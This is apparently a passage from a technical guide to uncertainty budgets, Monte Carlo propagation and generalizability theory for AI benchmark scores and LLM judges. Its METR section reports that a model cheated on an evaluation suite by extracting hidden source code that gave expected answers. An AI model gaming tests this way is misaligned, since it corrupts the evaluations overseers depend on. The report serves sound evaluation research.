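Adding more items to an evaluation may not reduce its uncertainty enough. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 ratings by language-model judges and points out that a judge's preference for particular systems doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. On MT-Bench, two judges rating 30 items were as reliable as one judge rating 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of items.

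### Checking the total against observed scatter

Evaluators can compare the variation in results that the budget predicts with the variation they observe. JCGM adds that this comparison should include only the components that could have varied between the observations.

In the example, all five runs used the same items, prompt, harness and grader, so the scatter of their totals can confirm only the estimate of run noise.

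Suppose three other teams had tested the model before its withdrawal, using the same 400 items and grader error rates but their own wordings and harnesses. Only the run, prompt and harness components differ between the four teams, so their corrected scores should have a standard deviation of about 0.030, not 0.043. If it is 0.06, the budget is probably missing a component, such as the effect of wordings that work well in one harness and badly in another. A standard deviation calculated from only four scores has a relative uncertainty of 42 percent, so 0.04 would not be alarming.

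*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) provides a real case for this check. It reports 23 complete runs of LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, with the same 95 tasks and the same configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the tasks succeeded or failed independently, the standard deviation could be at most √(0.694 × 0.306/95), or 4.7 points, and only if every task had the same 69 percent chance of success. With the example's run noise, it would be about 2.6 points.

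The 5.4 is uncertain by about 15 percent, so it doesn't rule out 4.7. But some tasks are surely easier than others, so it is much more likely that something moved many tasks up or down together. One possible cause is the evaluator, which writes new marking criteria for each task on every run. A budget based on independent tasks would have left out this shared variation, and adding tasks would not have averaged it away.

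### How budgets go wrong

Like physicists, chemists tend to understate their uncertainties. Thompson and Ellison (2011), in *Dark uncertainty*, found that uncertainties calculated by the GUM's approach were generally much smaller than the observed reproducibility of the same analytical methods. The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) suggests that this happens because analysts overlook important contributions and may unconsciously favour information that makes the uncertainty look small. An AI evaluator could show the same bias by borrowing a harness comparison that happens to show little variation.

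Response caching can hide a judge's inconsistency as well as a model's. At first, the software that passed Anand's requests to the judges returned stored copies for 99.8 percent of the repeated ratings. Anand discovered the problem only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response.

Some scores differ by more than any reasonable uncertainty budget can explain. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which collects results from several organisations, lists scores for Llama 3.2 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro of 20.9 percent from Hugging Face and 61.8 percent from Arcadia Impact. If each score had the example's uncertainty of 0.043, the gap would be almost seven times the standard uncertainty of the difference. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model. The scores probably estimate different measurands, so widening the interval would be wrong.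 It is often impossible to check whether two scores estimate the same measurand, because 98 percent of the 5,079 MMLU-Pro results in the collection lack at least one detail needed to reproduce them.

The opposite mistake is to count an effect twice. An evaluator who used the 5.4 points from LiveMCPBench as the run-to-run line should not add another line for the judge's inconsistency. The judge also ran again each time, so the 5.4 points already include it.

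Two copying errors are common enough to check for. One is omitting a sensitivity coefficient, which in the harness row would lower the total from 0.043 to 0.041. The other is entering limits or an expanded uncertainty as a standard uncertainty. Entering the harness limits of 0.03 directly would raise the total to 0.052.

Averaging over several judges can hide a shared bias. With five independent judges, the uncertainty from the choice of judge is 1/√5, or 0.45, of its single-judge value. But Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how each judge uses the scale. If the five judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.77 instead of 0.45, and even an unlimited number of such judges would not bring it below 0.71.

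## Monte Carlo propagation for bounded and nonlinear metrics

The law of propagation approximates the measurement model as linear near the best estimates, and using a coverage factor of 2 assumes that the result is roughly normal. The example's budget meets both conditions closely enough. If the grader's true-positive rate is off by two standard uncertainties in either direction, the corrected score becomes 0.677 or 0.738, compared with 0.675 or 0.736 under the linear approximation. The approximation is poor for some other metrics.

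### When the linear law fails

The usual formula, √[S(1 − S)/n], can understate the uncertainty of scores near 0 or 1. If a model passes all 100 items on a test, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, although passing 100 items doesn't prove that the model never fails.

Linear propagation can be inaccurate for a ratio with a small, uncertain denominator. Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10 percent of the time, with a standard uncertainty of 3 percentage points. The estimated cost per solved task is $20, and the linear law with k = 2 gives an interval of $8 to $32. But the k = 2 interval for the success rate is 4 to 16 percent, which corresponds to costs of $12.50 to $50, so the linear interval is too low at both ends.

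When a task has several steps that must all succeed, its success rate is a power of the per-step rate p. With ten steps and p = 0.90, the task's success rate is p¹⁰, or 0.349. If p has a standard uncertainty of 0.03, the sensitivity coefficient is 10p⁹ = 3.87 and the standard uncertainty of the result is 0.116. The linear law gives 0.35 ± 0.23, or 0.12 to 0.58.

A reader can check this interval by hand because p¹⁰ always rises with p. The interval for p is 0.84 to 0.96, so the interval for the result is 0.84¹⁰ to 0.96¹⁰, or 0.17 to 0.66. Raising p by 0.06 raises the result by 0.32, while lowering p by 0.06 lowers it by only 0.17. A difference this large is a good sign that the linear law will give a misleading interval.

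Transforming the ends of an interval works only with one uncertain input. With several inputs there is no single interval to transform, so an evaluator needs another method. Curves fitted to pass/fail data also need another method, because a computer finds the result by search and there is no simple formula to differentiate.

### The algorithm in Supplement 1

JCGM published a supplement to the GUM in 2008, numbered JCGM 101:2008, for these situations. It propagates whole probability distributions instead of standard deviations, using a Monte Carlo method, which means calculating with a large number of random draws. The steps are:

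1. Write down the measurement model and assign a probability distribution to each input.
2. Choose the number of trials, M.
3. For each trial, draw one value at random from every input's distribution.
4. Put each set of draws through the model. In the ten-step case, draws of 0.93, 0.88 and 0.91 give results of 0.484, 0.279 and 0.389.
5. Sort the M results from lowest to highest.
6. Take their average as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty, and read the interval off the sorted list. With 200,000 results, dropping the lowest 5,000 and the highest 5,000 leaves a 95 percent interval.

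The method needs no sensitivity coefficients and handles inputs from Type A and Type B evaluations the same way. The first step, assigning a distribution to each input, requires the most judgement. An input with firm limits still gets a rectangular distribution, as in the harness row. JCGM suggests a normal distribution when the evaluator knows only a best estimate and a standard uncertainty, and a t-distribution for a mean from a few normally distributed observations. Because the t-distribution has wider tails, using it for the six prompt wordings raises the standard uncertainty of the prompt row from 0.018 to 0.023 and the total from 0.043 to 0.046.

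The table shows the method applied to the ten-step task. A beta distribution only takes values between 0 and 1, whereas a normal distribution gives a small probability to success rates above 1.

| Method | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law, k = 2 | 0.35 | 0.116 | 0.12 to 0.58 |
| Monte Carlo, p normal | 0.37 | 0.124 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Monte Carlo, p beta with the same mean and spread | 0.37 | 0.114 | 0.16 to 0.60 |

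The Monte Carlo estimate is higher than 0.9¹⁰ because the average of p¹⁰ differs from the tenth power of the average p. JCGM notes that this happens with nonlinear models in general. Changing only the shape of the input distribution moves the upper end from 0.66 to 0.60, so an evaluator should report which distributions they used.

JCGM uses the Monte Carlo result as the reference for checking the linear law. If the two agree to the required accuracy, the evaluator can keep the simpler linear calculation.

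### How many trials

For a 95 percent interval, JCGM advises at least 200,000 trials, which is 10,000 divided by the 5 percent probability outside the interval. A million trials will often give the interval's length correctly to one or two significant digits, and they take a personal computer only a few seconds if the model is simple.

No fixed number of trials is sure to be enough, so the supplement also describes an adaptive rule. The evaluator runs more trials until twice the standard deviation of each result from simulation noise is below a tolerance. The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit of the standard uncertainty to be reported. In the ten-step case, an uncertainty of 0.12 gives a tolerance of 0.005. The estimate would meet this tolerance after about 2,500 trials, but the upper end of the interval would need about 48,000, because few draws fall in that tail.

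If each trial takes a lot of computation, JCGM accepts 50 or 100 trials as a fallback. The evaluator then assumes a normal distribution with the average and standard deviation of the trial results. This is less reliable than running many trials, but it still accounts for the model's nonlinearity.

### Symmetric or shortest interval

Many intervals contain 95 percent of the sorted results. The symmetric interval leaves out 2.5 percent at each end. The shortest interval is the narrowest that contains 95 percent, and an evaluator can find it by sliding a window along the sorted list. The two are identical for a normal distribution, but for the ten-step task with a normal p, the symmetric interval is 0.18 to 0.66 and the shortest is 0.15 to 0.61.

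The symmetric interval is easier to reuse because its endpoints convert directly when a reader changes a success rate to odds or a time to its logarithm. The shortest interval usually has to be recomputed on the new scale.

The shortest interval is better than the symmetric one when the results cluster at a limit. Suppose a model passes 100 of 100 items, and the evaluator initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The symmetric 95 percent interval is 0.964 to 0.9997, which excludes the most probable value, 1. The shortest interval is 0.971 to 1. JCGM asks that reports state which kind of interval they give.

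### Scores close to 1

Suppose the same automatic grader passes another model on 93 of 100 items, each run once. Correcting for the grader's true-positive rate of 0.95 and true-negative rate of 0.90 raises the score from 0.93 to 0.976. The linear law, applied only to uncertainty from the items and grader error, gives 0.976 ± 0.073, or 0.903 to 1.050, but accuracy cannot exceed 1.

Simulation can still produce corrected scores above 1. This happens whenever the drawn raw score exceeds the drawn true-positive rate, which occurs in about a quarter of the trials. At least three methods can bring the interval back within its limits.

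| Method | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Linear law | 0.903 to 1.050 |
| Truncate at 1 | 0.903 to 1 |
| Linear law on the logit scale | 0.63 to 0.999 |
| Flat prior from 0 to 1 | 0.89 to 0.998 |

Truncating is simple and doesn't change how often the interval contains the true value, because it removes only impossible values. But it can leave very little of the interval, or even nothing. If the model had passed all 100 items, the linear interval would be 1.013 to 1.105, all of which would be removed. In that case the grader's error rates probably don't apply to this model, since a grader with that true-positive rate would pass 100 correct answers in a row only about one time in 170.

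The logit scale replaces a score Y with log[Y/(1 − Y)], which has no upper or lower limit, so an interval calculated there always converts back to values between 0 and 1. This works well for the raw score, where 93 of 100 gives 0.86 to 0.97. It fails for the corrected score because the scale is too steep near 1 for a straight line to approximate it well. The lower end of the corrected interval is 0.63, which is much too low because a grader would be expected to pass only about 64 of 100 answers at that true accuracy, and it passed 93.

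A prior confined to 0 to 1 gives the most sensible result here. The evaluator starts by treating every accuracy in that range as equally likely, then updates on the 93 passes in 100 items and the hand checks of the grader. The estimate falls to about 0.96. Running the simulation and discarding the trials with impossible results gives almost the same interval. Supplement 1 does not cover prior information about the result, but JCGM says the supplement's treatment can be adapted to include it. However, the evaluator has to defend the prior, and with only 100 items a different one could move the lower end of the interval noticeably.

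### How the bootstrap differs

Many AI evaluators who say they simulated an interval have used the bootstrap, which resamples the data instead of drawing from stated distributions. For the example's 400 items, a computer picks 400 items at random from the same 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. The standard deviation of all the scores would be 0.020, the same as the uncertainty from items and runs. The computer must resample whole items, because resampling the 2,000 marks separately would understate the standard deviation as 0.010.

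The bootstrap needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it captures only effects that varied in the data. If the evaluator used only one harness, the bootstrap can't estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of harness. It also wrongly gives zero uncertainty for a perfect score, because every resample of 100 passes is another 100 passes.

An evaluator can combine bootstrap resampling with Monte Carlo propagation. Each trial resamples the items, draws the two grader rates and the harness correction from their stated distributions, and calculates one corrected score. Supplement 1 allows the output of an earlier simulation to serve as an input distribution, so a set of bootstrap results can serve as one too.

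### METR's time horizon

The best-known AI metric with a strongly skewed interval is METR's 50 percent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

METR (2026) describes the calculation in a post from March. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the passes and failures:

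probability of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about a tenth of h when β = 0.6.

METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap, resampling task families, then the tasks within them, then the attempts at each task, and refitting the curve each time. Resampling families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at one task often have the same outcome. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

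METR estimates at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends 39 hours above 16 and 7.5 hours below it. A symmetric interval of the same width around 16 hours would start at about −7 hours. The interval is skewed upward even on a logarithmic scale, since 55 is 3.4 times 16 but 16 is only 1.9 times 8.5.

The main reason is that the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. When a resample leaves out some of the long tasks that the model failed, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at a much longer task length, and no tasks beyond 30 hours constrain it. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In January, METR (2026) reported that adding tasks had helped. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from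 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks.

### What METR's interval leaves out

The bootstrap covers uncertainty from the choice of tasks and attempts, but not from METR's choices in the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a penalty in the fitting that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR then tried other reasonable changes to the analysis.

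| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Down by up to 35 percent for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Down 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, from about 12 hours to 7; usually within 5 to 10 percent for other models |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | Down 10 to 15 percent for recent models |
| Adjustment for errors in task length | Down about 30 percent for the strongest models, though anything from 0 to 60 percent is possible |

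Most of these results stay inside METR's intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the changes are mostly in the same direction, so they look more like bias than noise.

The fitted curve is also sensitive to short tasks, which seem irrelevant to a long horizon. When METR changed every attempt by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on these easy tasks had made the curve shallower, which moved its 50 percent point to a longer task length. A linear sensitivity coefficient would not have shown that better performance could lower the result.

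A bigger problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on the suite. In June, METR (2026) found that the model did so more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
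| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Beyond 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the attempts left several long tasks with no data, which explains the extreme upper limit. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Each treatment defines a different measurand, so it would be wrong to average the values or widen one interval to include the others.

METR has since also used other kinds of evidence. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 based capability testing on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

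### Errors that simulation can't repair

More trials reduce the noise of the simulation but do not correct errors in the measurement model. The ten-step calculation assumes that every task has the same per-step success rate. If half of the tasks are easy, with a rate of 0.99, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.81, the average rate is still 0.90, but the AI model finishes 51 percent of the tasks, not 35 percent. With a standard uncertainty of 0.03 in the per-step rate, the simulation's interval of 18 to 66 percent happens to include 51 percent. If the evaluator collected more data and reduced the uncertainty to 0.01, the interval would narrow to 28 to 43 percent and exclude it.

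Ignoring a dependence between inputs causes a similar error. All ten steps share one estimated rate, so each trial should draw p once and raise it to the tenth power. If a program draws ten separate values instead, their errors partly cancel, and it gives a standard uncertainty of 0.037 instead of 0.124.

Monte Carlo propagation also misses any source of uncertainty left out of the simulation, and adding the source doesn't always fix the problem. METR's task lengths already contain errors, and in its tests more noise tends to raise the 50 percent horizon. Drawing new errors around the recorded lengths would therefore add to the bias. METR instead measured how the result changed as it added noise, then extrapolated back to lengths with no error, which produced the adjustment of about 30 percent. Under the GUM, this adjustment is a correction for a systematic effect, and its own large uncertainty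 belongs in the budget.

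## Variance components and generalizability theory

The evaluator estimated each source of uncertainty in the example budget separately, which works well if the sources act independently. The main alternative is to vary several sources together in one experiment, for example by running every prompt wording on every item several times. Such a crossed experiment lets the evaluator estimate all the variance components at once, including interactions, such as a wording that helps on some items and hurts on others.

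### The theory

Generalizability theory is the usual framework for these experiments. Education researchers developed it for tests in which a student's score depends partly on which questions come up and who marks the answers. Lee Cronbach and colleagues published the founding text, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, in 1972, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is the standard reference for the formulas. Classical test theory, the older approach, splits a score into a true score and what Brennan calls "a single, undifferentiated random error term" in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, whereas generalizability theory splits the error by source.

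The object of measurement is whatever the score describes, such as a student or an AI system. A facet is a feature of the measurement procedure that could have been different, such as the items, judges, wordings or runs. A facet is random if its levels stand for a larger set that the claim covers, and a random facet gets a row in the uncertainty budget. A fixed facet is stated as a condition instead.

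In a generalizability study (G study), the evaluator collects crossed data and estimates the variance components. The evaluator then uses those components in a decision study (D study) to calculate how precise other designs would be, without running them.

Generalizability theory has one error variance for rankings and a larger one for scores, and an uncertainty budget for a score needs the larger one. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, gives an example with three tasks and two raters. The variance between the people tested is 0.25. The error variance is 0.09 for ranking them but 0.12 for comparing a person with a fixed standard, because a hard task or a strict rater lowers everyone's score without changing the order. The reliability is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, for rankings and 0.25/(0.25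 + 0.12), or 0.68, for comparisons with the standard.

### The example as a crossed experiment

The evaluator in the example has already run a G study. They ran each of the 400 items five times under each of the six wordings, which gives 12,000 marks. Each mark is the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a wording effect, an item-by-wording effect and run noise.

Analysis of variance calculates a mean square for each source of variation. The expected value of each mean square is a known combination of the variance components, so the evaluator can solve for the components, starting with run noise. Suppose the marks give these figures, where σ_I², σ_P², σ_IP² and σ_W² are the components for items, wordings, their interaction and run noise.

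| Source | Mean square | Expected value | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.0625 | σ_W² | 0.0625 |
| Items × wordings | 0.2125 | σ_W² + 5σ_IP² | 0.0300 |
| Wordings | 0.701 | σ_W² + 5σ_IP² + 2,000σ_P² | 0.00024 |
| Items | 3.74 | σ_W² + 5σ_IP² + 30σ_I² | 0.1175 |

Each multiplier is the number of marks averaged, which is five for each combination of item and wording, 2,000 for each wording and 30 for each item.

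The budget counted the interaction twice, once in the item line and once in the prompt line. The item line came from the scatter of item averages under one wording, so its variance of 0.1475 is the sum of 0.1175 for items and 0.0300 for the interaction. The prompt line came from the spread of six averages over the same 400 items, so its variance also includes 0.0300/400. Each line is correct on its own, for a claim that fixes the other facet.

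For a design with n_I items, n_P wordings and n_R runs, the squared uncertainty of the raw score is:

u² = σ_I²/n_I + σ_P²/n_P + σ_IP²/(n_I × n_P) + σ_W²/(n_I × n_P × n_R)

A D study puts other numbers into this formula.

| Items | Wordings | Runs | Calls | u of the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 2,000 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 5 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.017 |
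| 400 | 6 | 5 | 12,000 | 0.019 |

Running 1,000 items once under each of two wordings takes 2,000 calls and gives a smaller uncertainty than the evaluator got from 12,000 calls. The G study still needs repeated runs, because with one run per cell the interaction between items and wordings can't be separated from the run noise.

### Why more items cannot replace a second judge

Judged benchmarks have another facet, the language model that rates the answers. Suppose several systems answer the same items and several judges rate every answer. For comparing the systems, the error variance of a system's average rating is:

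σ_δ² = σ_SI²/n_I + σ_SJ²/n_J + σ_SIJ²/(n_I × n_J) + σ_E²/(n_I × n_J × n_R)

The subscripts S, I and J stand for systems, items and judges, and σ_E² is the variance between repeated ratings. σ_SI² is large if some systems do unusually well on particular items, and σ_SJ² is large if some judges favour particular systems. σ_SIJ² covers judges' preferences for systems that apply only to particular items. Item difficulty and judge severity do not appear because they shift every system's score equally and so cancel when systems are compared. For the error in a single system's score, the evaluator also adds σ_I²/n_I, σ_J²/n_J and σ_IJ²/(n_I × n_J).

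The reliability of the comparison is σ_S²/(σ_S² + σ_δ²), where σ_S² is the variance between systems. With one judge and a growing number of items, every term in σ_δ² shrinks towards zero except σ_SJ², so the reliability can't exceed:

limit with one judge = σ_S² / (σ_S² + σ_SJ²)

If a judge consistently prefers one system's style, scoring more items measures that preference more precisely but does not average it out. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* derives its ceiling on model rankings from the same algebra, with harnesses in place of judges.

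### How high the limit is

The formula follows from the model, but the size of the limit has to come from data. Most of the evidence on judges comes from two 2026 preprints, Messing's from April and Anand's from September.

Anand's 350,000 judgments cover 42 systems: 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges each rated the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a set that Anand had screened for questions that separate systems well.

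The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a copy of another judge served through a different provider. Anand added these three to study the judge facet and treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel. The table gives the single-judge limit for both panels and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 items and three runs.

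| Item set | Limit, nine-judge panel | Judges needed | Limit, six-judge panel | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Screened items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With all nine judges included, a single judge cannot reach a reliability of 0.8 on any of the four item sets, but with only the six current models as judges, it can on three of them. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers. The limits are also imprecise because the variance between systems is estimated from only 42 systems. For MT-Bench with the six judges, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

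How judges rate answers also matters. Anand used a generic rubric instead of MT-Bench's own. Switching to MT-Bench's instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, with the same systems, items and judges, raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three, at no extra cost per call.

Asking judges which of two answers is better nearly removed the limit. In a smaller test, four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini on 24 items, seeing each pair in both orders, and the limit was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and one system won 25 points more often. Presenting every pair in both orders cancels most of this bias but doubles the number of judge calls.

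A high reliability does not mean that the judges are right. On SummEval, a set of summaries that people have also rated, Anand raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959 by going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges, but the rank correlation with three human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Using human raters would not remove this limit either, because the experts' leanings towards particular systems, relative to the differences between systems, were at least two and a half times as large as the language models'.

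### Disagreement about single items

Messing's framework, Total Evaluation Error, instead aims to put a full error bar on the average score from one evaluation pipeline. In one experiment, on safety classification, Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, three for each of 12 types of hazard, and collected responses from four models. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt with a response. Three judges then classified every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

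The interaction between items and judges was the largest component, accounting for 43.9 percent of the variance of a single verdict. Repeated calls accounted for about 28 percent, and differences between items for about 18 percent. The judges called 94 percent of the items safe and mostly agreed on them. They disagreed on the few borderline cases, usually about whether a refusal was good enough.

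For this design, the D study projected that doubling the number of items would cut the variance of the average by 38.7 percent and that using only one judge would raise it by 106 percent.

The interaction's 43.9 percent share depends on how the analyst models a yes/no verdict. Messing used a linear model, in which components are in units of probability. In a log-odds model, the interaction's share was 87 percent. Log-odds stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so a change from 94 to 98 percent is 1.14 units, while a change from 50 to 54 percent is only 0.16. When almost every item is safe, disagreement about the few exceptions therefore dominates everything else. The interaction was the largest component in both models, but neither percentage would apply to a benchmark with a different pass rate. The linear model is easier to use in an uncertainty budget because its components are on the same scale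 as the score.

The interaction's share also depends on the judges and items. To test whether the judges disagreed only because they differed in ability, Messing had three panels rate 24 of the items. The interaction's share was 23.8 percent for the original judges, 28.3 percent for three open-weight models and 60.6 percent for three frontier models. Messing concludes that differences in ability do not explain the disagreement. The evidence is thin, because if only 6 percent of items are borderline, a sample of 24 would typically contain one or two. The original judges' share fell from 43.9 percent to 23.8 percent on the smaller sample.

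MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with five wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats, for a total of 72,000 calls.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Items within a subject category | 43.4% |
| Items × models | 20.6% |
| Repeated calls | 19.8% |
| Items × wordings | 7.6% |
| Categories | 6.2% |
| Wordings × models | 1.5% |
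| Wordings | 0.5% |
| Models | 0.5% |

In simulations with the same number of calls, the D study's split of the budget (more items first, then more wordings) halved the error in estimated accuracy compared with using a single wording. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value at least 98 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 93 percent for the usual method.

A small G study can be accurate enough for choosing a design, though a published interval needs better data. Messing repeated an analysis of political ideology ratings with 30 items, three wordings and five repeats instead of 150 items, five wordings and eight repeats. The smaller study cost $16 instead of $75 and ranked the variance components in the same order. It underestimated the variance of the average by 25.5 percent for ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, but came within 5.8 percent for pairwise comparisons.

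### Why studies disagree about prompts

Messing found that wording accounted for 0.5 percent of the variance on MMLU, while Anand found that prompt configuration accounted for 55.7 percent on MT-Bench. The figures differ mostly because the two studies divided by different totals. Messing divided by all the variance in the marks, including differences between items, whereas Anand divided by the variance between systems, which was only about 4.5 percent of the total. Prompt configuration therefore accounted for about 2.5 percent of the variance of a single rating in Anand's study.

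The object of measurement differs too. Anand treated each combination of model and configuration as a separate system. If the model alone is the object, configuration becomes a source of error, and MT-Bench's single-judge limit with nine judges falls from 0.600 to 0.404. A developer choosing a complete set-up can use the higher figure, but someone comparing models needs the lower one.

Messing's 0.5 percent also leaves out the interactions of wording with items and with models. Including them raises the share of variance involving wording to 9.6 percent. Most of this is the wordings × items interaction, which contributes less to the variance of the mean score as the number of items grows.

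The share of variance attributed to prompts also depends on the kind of prompts a study uses. Messing's variants were paraphrases of one instruction, written by a language model, while Anand's configurations need not be paraphrases and so could change how a model answers. Messing also cites Haase and colleagues (2026), who attributed 36 percent of the variance in creative tasks to the prompt. Their breakdown had no component for items, which makes every other share larger.

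The scoring format probably explains some of the rest. On a multiple-choice test, a prompt that produces longer answers raises the score only if more of them are correct, but a judge may reward length itself. In Anand's data, response length explained 13 to 17 percent of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. On the screened items, many of which set limits on format and length, prompt configuration explained none of the variance between systems. These results are consistent with prompts affecting ratings through length, though Anand did not test this.

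The two preprints also report seemingly contradictory effects of pairwise scoring, but both results can be correct. In Messing's ideology experiment, moving from ratings to pairwise comparisons raised the share of variance involving judges from 14.5 to 49.7 percent, whereas in Anand's test, comparisons almost eliminated the judges' leanings towards particular systems. Messing's judges had strong but differing position preferences, which counterbalancing did not fully remove. One judge picked the first answer 5 to 15 percent of the time and another 55 to 71 percent. Such a habit adds to the judge component but does not favour any system if each one appears in both positions. An evaluator should check which component matters for the claim before copying either design.

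### Crossed experiments compared with budgets

A crossed experiment measures interactions that a line-by-line budget usually sets to zero, but it needs a lot of replicated data. Messing's 50,760 calls were cheap because each one returned a single short verdict. The same design for an agent that costs $2 per attempt would cost about $100,000.

Facets with few levels are a problem for both approaches. Messing reports that with only about three levels, nominal 95 percent intervals contain the true value only 80 to 90 percent of the time, and recommends simulating the interval instead. An estimated variance component can also be negative when the true value is close to zero. Analysts usually report a negative estimate as zero, but a zero estimated from three judges is weak evidence that the choice of judge does not affect scores.

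Crossed experiments also can't measure the effect of anything the evaluator did not vary, or detect a bias that all the judges share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. The models agreed with each other more than with expert raters, and their ratings were often negatively related to how much the pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15 percent of the error, so averaging over more models would have left most of it in place.

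A component's name can also mislead when the data come from a leaderboard instead of a planned experiment. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) split the variance in scores for over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard by benchmark, architecture, type of deployment and contributor. The contributor accounted for about 9 percent, more than architecture or deployment. They caution that this is not the effect of a person, because the category also includes differences in training and documentation. They had no facet for prompt wording, so they couldn't estimate how much wording matters.

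A budget accepts Type B entries, so it can include sources that nobody varied, such as the harness in the example. But those entries seldom come with information about interactions.

### Using estimated components in a budget

Generalizability theory fits easily into a GUM uncertainty budget. The GUM's six worked examples include an analysis of variance, and a variance component estimated this way is an ordinary Type A entry. The evaluator divides each component by the number of levels that the reported score averages over, then takes the square root to get the standard uncertainty. Each interaction gets its own row.

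If the analysis used log-odds, the evaluator first converts the standard deviation to the scale of the score by multiplying it by p(1 − p), where p is the score. For a score of 0.70, a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds becomes 0.021. This linear approximation is poor for scores near 0 or 1.

In the example, four rows from the crossed experiment replace the old rows for items, runs and prompt. The harness and grader rows are unchanged.

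| Source | Evaluation | u(xᵢ) | cᵢ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Type A, σ_I²/400 | 0.0171 | 1.18 | 0.0202 |
| Prompt wording | Type A, σ_P² | 0.0156 | 1.18 | 0.0184 |
| Items × wordings | Type A, σ_IP²/400 | 0.0087 | 1.18 | 0.0102 |
| Runs | Type A, σ_W²/2,000 | 0.0056 | 1.18 | 0.0066 |
| Harness | Type B, limits ±0.03 | 0.0173 | 1.18 | 0.0204 |
| Grader's true-positive rate | Type A, 140 answers | 0.0184 | −0.83 | 0.0153 |
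| Grader's true-negative rate | Type A, 60 answers | 0.0387 | 0.35 | 0.0134 |
| **Combined standard uncertainty** | | | | **0.041** |

Removing the double count lowers the total from 0.043 to 0.041. If the evaluator reports the mean of all six wordings, the same correction lowers the total from 0.038 to 0.036. Both reductions are small, but they would be larger if the interaction were larger.

The table still assumes that the harness affects every item and wording alike, because only one harness was available. With two or three harnesses, the evaluator could cross them with a few wordings on a subset of the items. This would estimate the spread between harnesses poorly, but it could show whether a wording that works well in one harness works badly in another.

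## Frequentist and Bayesian readings of the interval

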